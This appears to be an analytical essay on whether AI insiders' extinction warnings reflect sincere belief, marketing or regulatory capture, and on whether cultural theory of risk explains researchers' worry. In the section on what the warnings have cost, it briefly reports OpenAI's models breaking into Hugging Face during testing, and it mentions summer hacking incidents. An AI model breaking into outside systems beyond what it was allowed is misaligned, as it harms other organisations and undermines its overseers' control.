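A warning of catastrophe can serve as advertising, influence regulation or distract attention, whether or not the speaker believes it. A roofer who tells a homeowner that her roof will soon leak stands to gain from the warning, but he may believe it and may be right. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists publicity, influence over regulators and distraction among the benefits that technology companies get from talk of extinction. It adds that well-meaning academics can unintentionally promote those companies' interests.

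If warnings of catastrophe benefit the AI industry, that can explain insiders' high estimates only if it led them to raise their own estimates or to state higher ones than they believe.

### The critics' case

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a study of AI regulation in the United States, defines it as criticism that depends on hype about the technology it criticises and adds to that hype. For example, Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use emotion recognition systems to pick out dissidents in public with great accuracy. The study says this takes the sellers' claims at face value, and that a law based on Merkley's worry would not protect job applicants from the same software.

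LeCun (2023), then Meta's chief AI scientist, recommended Vinsel's essay and described criti-hype as work that magnifies imagined dangers and mirrors the hype of a technology's promoters. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode about the essay, applied the idea to warnings of AI doom. But Vinsel's criticism is strongest against people who take a company's word for what its product can do. Insiders can test the product themselves, although they too must guess what later versions will do.

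In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who promise an AI paradise and people who fear an AI apocalypse both wrongly assume that today's text generators are on the way to becoming all-powerful minds. They say both groups make the products look more impressive than they are, while the real damage falls on workers and on people whom automated systems misjudge. Their argument depends on that assumption being wrong. If AI could become that powerful, warnings about it would be worth heeding even though they would still be good publicity.

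The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI regulation in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. When the United States banned alcohol, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was destroying society, and bootleggers profited because it removed their legal competitors. In Andreessen's analogy, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups and free models. He expects the executives to get their way. He also suspects that people paid to warn about AI are bootleggers.

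That October Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models, which anyone can download. Hinton answered that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, and that this hardly fitted a plot by large companies. LeCun replied that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, were "inadvertently" helping companies that wanted to ban open research, thereby conceding that both men were sincere.

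The critics have interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and Meta was giving its models away when LeCun defended open research. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that AI's current problems deserve full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). Dismissing every statement made by someone with an interest would mean ignoring most of this debate.

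### When danger is good for business

Companies usually lose customers when people think their products are dangerous. The exceptions are unusual, but AI fits them fairly well.

Sometimes a product's danger shows that it has the quality customers want. An insecticide maker wants buyers to think its product is deadly to insects but safe for children. Similarly, an AI system able to outwit its makers could presumably do a lot of useful office work. Asked about the summer's hacking incidents, Max Junestrand, who runs the AI company Legora, said that some of the industry's messages may be marketing that exaggerates what its systems can do (Dima, 2026, *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*).

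A warning also does less harm to sales if the danger comes from future systems rather than current products. Hubinger fears superintelligence but considers current models a low risk, so his warning gives a law firm no reason to cancel its subscription. Cancelling also wouldn't protect the firm's lawyers, because a superintelligence that killed everyone would kill them whether or not they were customers.

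Frightening warnings can still shrink a market. If a warning cuts total demand by a tenth, a company with 30 percent of sales gains revenue only if its share rises above a third (30 ÷ 0.9). The warning would have to impress the company's own customers, or hurt its rivals, enough to make up for the lost demand.

Nuclear power met none of these conditions. A reactor's danger did not make its electricity more valuable than electricity from coal, and people who lived near a proposed reactor could protect themselves by opposing it. Companies were so worried about the cost of an accident that Congress limited their liability in 1957. Chemical companies also gained from reassuring the public. After Rachel Carson warned about pesticides in *Silent Spring* in 1962, Monsanto published a parody in which insects overran a country without pesticides.

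Commercial pressure therefore pushed earlier experts towards reassurance, while it pushes AI company staff towards both reassurance and alarm. This pressure probably changes what people say more easily than what they believe. The three General Electric engineers resigned before they campaigned against reactors, whereas Hubinger published his estimate while leading a team at Anthropic. Part of the contrast between AI insiders and earlier experts may come from what their employers tolerated.

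### Rules that keep rivals out

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the companies it should be controlling, can happen without bribery. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but half for one that earns $40 million. The large company may gain more from losing its small rivals than it pays to comply.

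The theory that large AI companies warn of catastrophe in order to get strict rules depends on which rules they want, and their response to SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, counts somewhat against it. The bill would have imposed safety duties mainly on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most start-ups would have been exempt. OpenAI, Google and Meta nevertheless opposed it, while Anthropic cautiously supported an amended version. The governor vetoed the bill.

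It is more consistent with another accusation in *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural*, that talk of extinction lets companies appear to want regulation while avoiding rules on products they already sell. But critics can't make both accusations about the same law, because a law too weak to affect large companies won't bankrupt small ones either.

In the July 2026 petition "Pacing the Frontier", employees of rival companies asked for tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,100 people signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, according to Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies.

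The signatories wanted governments to be able to "buy time" if AI began to improve itself faster than institutions could cope with. They didn't ask for a pause or propose slowing today's models. Because they didn't specify what tools governments should have, it is too early to say whether the result would favour large companies. Some signatories warned against that outcome.

Altman didn't sign. According to The Straits Times, he said a slowdown must not feel like regulatory capture or collusion among the leading companies. Kommersant's *Politico*, a report on American opinion about AI, notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might break US antitrust law if they jointly decided to slow down.

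His concern is hard to dispel, because companies can have the same reasons to join a safety agreement as to join a cartel. Each company may prefer to race while the others hold back, but all may prefer holding back together to racing together. Leo Gao of OpenAI described this problem, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Executives could sign the same agreement because they feared for their lives or only because they wanted to spend less on computers.

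The terms of an agreement would be better evidence of motive. A cartel would want to restrict the sale of existing products and keep inspectors away, whereas people who feared superintelligence would want to restrict the automation of AI research and have outsiders check compliance.

### Whether people with less at stake worry less

There is little sign that people with nothing to sell are calmer about catastrophe, which they should be if commercial interest produced the fear. Hinton had left Google when he began his public campaign, and Bengio was a university professor in Montreal. About half of the published researchers in the latest ESPAI survey gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance, and their answers brought them no publicity.

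The small surveys by Bensinger and Field even suggest the opposite, since staff of MIRI, a non-profit, were more worried than OpenAI's staff, and academics were more worried than people in industry.

Andreessen would answer that non-profits and professors also have a stake, because alarm attracts donations, grants and attention. That is a fair reason not to treat them as disinterested, but it is a different claim from saying that their warnings serve the industry, since a charity that wants to ban superintelligence is not advertising OpenAI's products.

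Executives' public statements fit their companies' business interests better than their employees' do. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has played down the danger and accused those who warn about it of exaggerating, according to Dima. Nvidia sells chips to many AI developers, so it gains when they all build more and loses if rules drive some of them out. Self-interest could explain both the warnings from closed-model companies and the reassurances from chip makers and open-model companies. But it is a weaker guide to what employees will say, since staff from Nvidia and Meta also signed "Pacing the Frontier".

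An anonymous survey of frontier company staff would also test whether they exaggerate the risk in public to help their employers. If they do, their anonymous estimates should be lower than their public ones.

### What the warnings have cost

The Wire Science published an essay on why the people who profit from AI lead the calls to worry about extinction. One of its explanations is that pointing to a hypothetical threat requires much less sacrifice than dealing with present harms. Many warnings do require almost no sacrifice. For example, an Anthropic employee took little risk in signing a letter that her chief executive had also signed.

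Resigning can cost an insider more than issuing a warning. Coxon insisted that his post was not a marketing ploy, but some commentators were unconvinced, according to Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*. His denial isn't evidence, since a marketer would have said the same. But he left before his Anthropic shares vested, which is evidence that the post wasn't marketing. He may have wanted attention or a clear conscience, but he can't have been trying to raise the value of shares he was giving up.

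OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is harder to interpret. After its models broke into Hugging Face, the company paused testing while it improved the security of its test environments. In September, according to Kommersant, Altman said OpenAI would not go public that year because of safety concerns. Later that month, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI was shelving the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

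Such acts are evidence of sincere fear only if a company without that fear would have been unlikely to do the same. Let *C* be the cost of an act, *R* the benefit to the company from protecting its reputation and avoiding legal trouble, and *V* the value it places on making a catastrophe less likely. A company that doesn't believe in the danger acts only if *R* > *C*, while one that does acts if *R* + *V* > *C*. The act therefore shows that a company believes in the danger only if *C* lies between *R* and *R* + *V*.

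The pause in testing probably doesn't meet this condition. Any company whose software had broken into another firm's systems would want to repair its test environment before continuing, if only to avoid lawsuits. Companies also faced legal pressure from the government. The Straits Times reported that earlier in 2026 the US government had invoked national security to block new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that both companies complied until it reversed the orders. A company that expects such an order loses little by pausing before it arrives.

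Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence, because OpenAI gave up or at least delayed the income from a new product. But companies also hold back products over ordinary defects, as a car maker might with faulty brakes. OpenAI's decision suggests that it takes some safety failures seriously, but reveals very little about how likely it thinks extinction is. The postponed share sale is also ambiguous, because companies delay such sales for many reasons, and a prospectus would have required OpenAI to describe its risks to investors under threat of legal liability.

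It would be stronger evidence if a company gave up a large profit without a recent accident, the threat of a government order or a promise that its rivals would do the same. None of these acts clearly qualifies. The companies may still be sincere, because executives who expect someone else to build superintelligence anyway may think it useless to stop alone.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

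*Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords similarly called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though its committee did not rule out catastrophe.

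The claim that warnings of catastrophe distract from AI's immediate harms is easier to test than anyone's motives. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. People read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction, and headlines about catastrophe did not reduce that concern. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards.

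Hoes concluded, in a statement from the University of Zurich, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. The experiments measured the concern of people who had just read headlines, but the critics are mainly afraid of what governments and journalists will neglect. Even if a person can worry about both kinds of risk, a legislature that spends a week on extinction has a week less for surveillance or workers' pay.

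Warnings of extinction are also a poor way to rouse the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that messages about existential risk mobilised them least. They argue that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. A company that wanted voters to demand rules against its rivals would therefore do better to talk about unemployment, though talk of extinction might suit a company that wanted voters to do nothing.

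### Whether the public thinks the warnings are genuine

In September 2026, a poll for Politico asked people in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany whether AI laboratory employees truly believe that "AI will kill us all" or are using such warnings as marketing. In all six countries, more people thought the warnings were sincere than thought they were marketing, according to Dima. Only 26 percent of Americans called them a marketing stunt (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*).

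Landymore concludes that the public largely accepts AI leaders' warnings. The 26 percent figure alone doesn't show this, because some of the other respondents may have had no opinion, and those who think the leaders are sincere may still think them wrong. A separate question provides better evidence: 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Trump voters were more likely than Harris voters to suspect marketing, and Trump had called the warnings a hoax, but 60 percent of his voters still saw at least a moderate risk.

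Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who distrust an executive may still believe him when he calls his product dangerous, for the same reason that courts often give extra weight to statements that harm the speaker's own interests. This reasoning fails if the warning helps the executive, as the critics claim it does.

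If the companies meant to win public support by frightening people, they have had little success. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent of Americans thought slowing AI development would be good and 13 percent thought it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Only 11 percent thought AI was having a positive effect on society. Investors and business customers matter more to the companies' income and may react differently, but these polls didn't measure their views separately.

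The companies also do not need fear of extinction to win support for regulation. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that people supported six proposed policies, including compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The testers failed to make a plausible case for worrying when they cited other people's warnings.

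## Cultural theory and the worried technology enthusiast

Money can bias a person's view of a danger. In their 1982 book *Risk and Culture*, the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people's ideas of a good society can too. In their view, people readily believe in dangers that give them a reason to condemn behaviour they already dislike, and dismiss dangers that would discredit their own way of life. This cultural theory of risk suggests which people are likely to be calm about technology, and AI researchers seem to fit the description.

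### Four outlooks on danger

Douglas classified ways of life along two dimensions, as Kahan explains in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*. "Group" is how much people depend on one another and do things together. "Grid" is how far rules about rank, sex, age or family decide what each person may do. Combining the two gives four outlooks:

| Outlook | Group ties | Social rules | Expected attitude to danger |
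|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Strong | Weak | Fears pollution and other harm from industry |
| Hierarchical | Strong | Strong | Trusts the authorities on technology, fears disorder |
| Individualist | Weak | Weak | Dismisses dangers that would justify restricting business |
| Fatalist | Weak | Strong | Sees little point in trying to reduce risks |

Suppose a newspaper reports that a factory is poisoning a river. An egalitarian who thinks big companies make society unjust will find the report easy to believe. An individualist will notice that it could lead to new restrictions on business and look for flaws in it. A hierarchist will also doubt it, because it implies the people in charge are incompetent.

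Douglas and Wildavsky thought people held such beliefs because the beliefs helped to sustain their way of life. Many social scientists find this implausible, since a group's needs can't by themselves make anyone believe something. In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) propose a psychological process instead. Someone whose friends all admire industry could lose their respect by siding with its critics, so she judges the critics' evidence more harshly. She sincerely believes her conclusion, unlike someone who merely conforms in public.

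Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, developed questionnaires to measure the outlooks in the early 1990s. He built separate scales for egalitarianism, individualism and hierarchy from statements such as "Private profit is the main motive for hard work", using two surveys of people in San Francisco and Oakland. In his 1991 study, people's scores correlated with which social problems worried them. He added a scale for fatalism a year later.

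Kahan's main objection to Dake's scales is that one person can score high on several of them. If someone is both a strong egalitarian and a strong hierarchist, the theory doesn't predict what she will fear. Kahan and his collaborators therefore use two continuous scales, one from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism to communitarianism, which give each person a single position. Their version replaces Douglas's fatalist with someone like a cowboy who resents government interference but runs his own ranch by strict rules of rank. He would worry about social deviance but not about global warming.

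### The white male effect

Paul Slovic, one of the Oregon psychologists, found a related pattern by accident. "We just happened to run the data by race and gender," he told Science News for *Risky Business*.

*Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) reports telephone interviews with 1,512 Americans in the winter of 1992–93. Respondents rated the health risks of 25 hazards, from nuclear power to suntanning, on a four-point scale. White men gave lower ratings than white women for all 25, while nonwhite men and women differed only on stress. Biology is therefore a poor explanation for the gap between white men and white women, since it should have produced a similar gap between nonwhite men and women.

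Flynn and his colleagues then looked for the white men most responsible for the difference. They started with the man who had the lowest average rating and kept adding the next lowest until the remaining white men had the same average as everyone else in the sample. This took 246 of the 616 white men, or 40 percent (later papers say 30 percent or a third). Compared with all other respondents, these 246 were better educated, richer and more conservative:

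| | 246 low-rating white men | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| College or postgraduate degree | 42.7% | 26.3% |
| Household income above $50,000 | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| Politically conservative | 48.0% | 33.2% |
| Trust the experts and engineers who build, run and regulate nuclear plants | 62.6% | 39.7% |
| Think the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights | 42.7% | 30.9% |

Flynn and colleagues suggest that white men may see less risk because they "create, manage, control, and benefit" from so much of it, but say their data can't fully test this. Kahan and colleagues would say instead that some white men see less risk because they are protecting an identity. Their standing depends on industry and traditional social ranks, which talk of danger would discredit.

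The table doesn't show that white men fall into two distinct groups, because removing the lowest scorers from any group raises its average. If all white men's ratings had followed a single bell curve centred about two-thirds of a standard deviation below everyone else's, removing the lowest 40 percent would also have closed the gap. The contrast in attitudes does still show that low ratings go with trust in institutions and their experts.

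### How well AI researchers fit

AI researchers mostly like technology, and as a group they are largely male, well educated and well paid, like Flynn's 246 men. To distrust the people developing AI, they would have to distrust themselves. So one would expect them to rate the risks of AI low. The high probabilities of extinction or disempowerment in ESPAI seem to contradict this, and Hubinger's estimate seems to contradict it even more.

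AI experts as a whole may fit the prediction better than those figures suggest. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compared how AI experts and registered American voters judged 18 scenarios of large-scale harm from AI. The voters rated existential risks as more likely than the experts did, which is the usual pattern for earlier technologies. ESPAI's figures are still just as strange, because an expert can be calmer than a voter and give extinction a 5 or 10 percent chance. But the result does mean that the people who depart most clearly from the prediction are safety specialists and some frontier company staff.

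The prediction also guesses researchers' values from their sex and salaries, which are weak evidence. Most of the white men in Flynn's sample were not among the 246, and many AI researchers aren't white. *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, an earlier paper on identity-protective cognition, mentions studies in which Asian and Taiwanese-American men rated certain risks about as low as white men did. This would extend the pattern to more of the profession, but those studies weren't about AI.

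Flynn and colleagues cite research in which women in the physical sciences rated nuclear risks higher than their male colleagues did. In ESPAI, however, women generally expected less extreme outcomes from AI than men did, whether good or bad.

### Values measured in technology workers

It is better to ask people about their values than to guess. In the spring of 2021, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 master's students, using items adapted from Kahan's scales (*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, 2023). The students had just finished a course on AI at Georgia Tech, and most already worked in computing or another technical field.

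The students were roughly half a standard deviation less individualist than the public, somewhat more egalitarian, and further to the left. In these respects they differed greatly from the conservative men in Flynn's survey and from the popular image of the libertarian programmer. They did fit that image in being less sceptical of technology and less averse to risk than the public.

Among the public, egalitarians tended to support AI more than others did, contrary to what cultural theory would predict and to their scepticism about many other technologies. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may expect automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. Individualists also supported AI more. Conservatives were more hesitant than liberals about using AI, although they were overrepresented among the men least worried about nuclear plants and pesticides.

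These results have two large limits. Only 11.8 percent of the students worked directly in AI, so they can't represent researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic. The questions also covered uses such as medical diagnosis, predictive policing and self-driving cars, not extinction, and a person could welcome AI in hospitals but still be terrified of superintelligence.

### A close group with egalitarian values

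Cultural theory could still explain their worry if AI safety researchers aren't typical technologists. On this account, they form a close community that distrusts large companies racing for profit, and Douglas and Wildavsky expected egalitarian groups like this to see catastrophe in industry. A shared danger also helps hold such a group together, because it gives members a way to identify who is behaving badly.

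The community is close, with its own forums, funders and jargon, but the claim that it is egalitarian is conjecture. Many of its members work for the companies that egalitarians would have to condemn, and some signed "Pacing the Frontier" alongside their own chief executives. If anything, O'Shaughnessy's results suggest that egalitarian values make people friendlier to AI.

The theory also predicts that certain fears occur together. An egalitarian who fears AI because she dislikes big industry would also worry about nuclear power, pesticides and pollution. If safety researchers did not worry about nuclear power and genetically modified crops, their fear of AI would need another explanation.

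Some cultural theorists think that outlooks belong to institutions, and that people change theirs as they move between workplaces. If so, a researcher's private politics wouldn't matter, and an engineer who left a safety team to sell advertising software should lose much of her fear. Coxon found that colleagues at Anthropic had internalized the stakes more than many at OpenAI had, which fits this view. But people choose their employers, and Kahan points out that a proper test would therefore have to move them between workplaces at random. He doubts that such a test would support the idea.

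### Individualists who fear losing control

Perhaps AI threatens the freedom that individualists care about. One item on Kahan's scale is "The government should stop telling people how to live their lives." Anyone who agrees has at least as much reason to object to a superintelligence that tells people how to live, and a permanent loss of human control would end individual freedom.

But the theory also gives individualists an equally good reason to dismiss the danger. If AI could kill everyone, governments have a strong case for restricting the companies that build it, and individualists are supposed to doubt claims that lead to such restrictions. Andreessen's attack on AI regulation is roughly what the theory would predict from an individualist, though his score on Kahan's scale is unknown. The theory would therefore be confirmed whether or not individualists feared AI, unless someone specified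 beforehand which motive should be stronger.

The only data on technology workers here also undercut the starting point, since O'Shaughnessy's students were less individualist than the public.

### Belief in what technology can do

A simpler explanation is that AI researchers expect the technology to become extremely powerful, and that this makes them both hopeful and afraid. This fits the evidence better than the other two explanations. Many ESPAI respondents combined hope with fear, and LEAP's experts thought catastrophe much more likely if AI progressed rapidly. The students in O'Shaughnessy's study were much more positive than the public about AI's benefits to society, by 0.82 points on a five-point scale, but they were also slightly more supportive of managing it carefully.

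Nuclear engineers also had high hopes for their technology, but most of them were calm about its risks. They may have worried less than AI insiders do because a reactor's benefit and its danger come from different things. More electricity doesn't make a meltdown more likely, and engineers could hope to contain the radioactivity while selling the power. With AI, the ability to do a scientist's work is similar to the ability that would make a hostile system hard to stop.

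This explanation draws little on cultural theory, though. Neither group nor grid measures how powerful a person expects machines to become, and neither does the techno-scepticism scale. A researcher could disagree with one of that scale's items, "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies", and still expect superintelligence by 2035.

Field's survey points the same way. Some experts see AI as a tool and others see it as an agent, but this is a disagreement about machines, and two people with identical politics could have it. The survey also found that 78 percent of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A majority that large probably includes people with quite different ideas of a good society.

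### How much worldviews explain

The theory may also be too weak to explain much about AI researchers. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, who also criticised the psychometric approach to risk, has argued in detail that the theory is weak. European studies that used a British version of Dake's scales explained only about 5 percent of the variation in people's risk ratings. In *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, Sjöberg (1998) tested whether the scales worked better in the United States by giving the American originals to 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California.

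Sjöberg got the same pattern of correlations as Dake, but the effects were small. On average, the three scales explained 9.3 percent of the variation in how seriously people took 36 problems facing society, and 3.4 percent of the variation in how they rated 51 risks. He concluded that cultural theory "simply is wrong".

Explaining 3.4 percent of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18. If scores follow bell curves, you could use whether someone's outlook inclines them to more or less worry than average to guess whether their risk rating is above or below average. You would be right about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

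Defenders of the theory have several replies:

- **The scales are unreliable, so they hide a stronger link.** Sjöberg calculated that correcting for this would raise the European figure only from 5 to 7 percent.
- **An average hides the cases where worldviews matter most.** This is true, but in Sjöberg's data those cases were mostly things like poverty and racial injustice, not technology. Dake's egalitarianism scale even includes the statement that racial injustice is a very serious problem, so it is no surprise that people who score high on it are concerned about racial injustice.
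- **The overall pattern is the one the theory predicts.** Sjöberg answers that such weak correlations could come from differences in sex or education that researchers didn't control for.
- **Better scales give better results.** Kahan thinks Dake's scales were poor, and he adds that nobody should expect American questions to work in Sweden or Brazil. The second point can't rescue them in Fresno. The first might, since Sjöberg didn't test Kahan's scales.

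Sjöberg's sample was small and came from one church, so his exact percentages don't deserve much weight. But even if they were several times too low, worldviews would explain little of the alarm among AI insiders. Suppose a group of researchers differs from the public by half a standard deviation in outlook, as O'Shaughnessy's students did on individualism. If the correlation between outlook and perceived risk is 0.18, the group's average risk rating should differ from the public's by about 0.09 standard deviations. If estimates of the probability of extinction had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the difference would be less than two points, and even a correlation of 0.5 would raise it to only five.

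### Recent studies of worldviews and AI

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found a stronger connection. Their model explained 26 percent of the variation in whether Americans thought AI would benefit society, compared with 11 percent when they removed the direct influence of people's values. But two of the four values in the model were aversion to risk and scepticism about technology, and the scepticism scale included the statement "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable". Agreeing with that is close to giving an opinion of AI. The figures don't show how much the other two values, individualism and egalitarianism, would explain by themselves. *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) has the same problem, since it found that Americans' concern about AI was related to whether they favoured precaution or unrestricted innovation.

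*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) sorted 5,255 American adults into four classes by their answers to nine questions about AI. The classes more concerned about AI also rated road dangers as more serious, which the study treats as evidence that a worldview lies behind both. However, it inferred the worldviews from the answers instead of measuring them, and the pattern may instead reflect a tendency in some people to rate every danger high. In Fresno, a person's general tendency to see risks, together with trust and general dissatisfaction, explained 48 percent of the variation in ratings of any particular risk. Adding Dake's worldview scales raised that by less than one percentage point.

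Other work measures culture by country. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of public discussion about ChatGPT, tests the hypothesis that people from more individualist societies view it more favourably. Whatever the result, a comparison between countries can't show which people within one country, let alone one company, are afraid.

Cultural theory is mainly a theory of why a society splits into factions over a risk, and Americans have not split over AI as they have over the climate. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reports that AI "is not a polarized issue" among American adults, although Republicans and Democrats differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. In the Politico poll, Trump voters were almost as likely as Americans in general to see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Americans could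 still split over AI if one party takes up the cause of slowing it down, and people might then start to choose what to fear according to their party.

AI Impacts could test the theory on researchers with little effort. The short version of Kahan's scales has only twelve items, and if about 240 people answered both those and the extinction question, there would be an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.18. The items would need some adjustment for the many respondents who aren't American.
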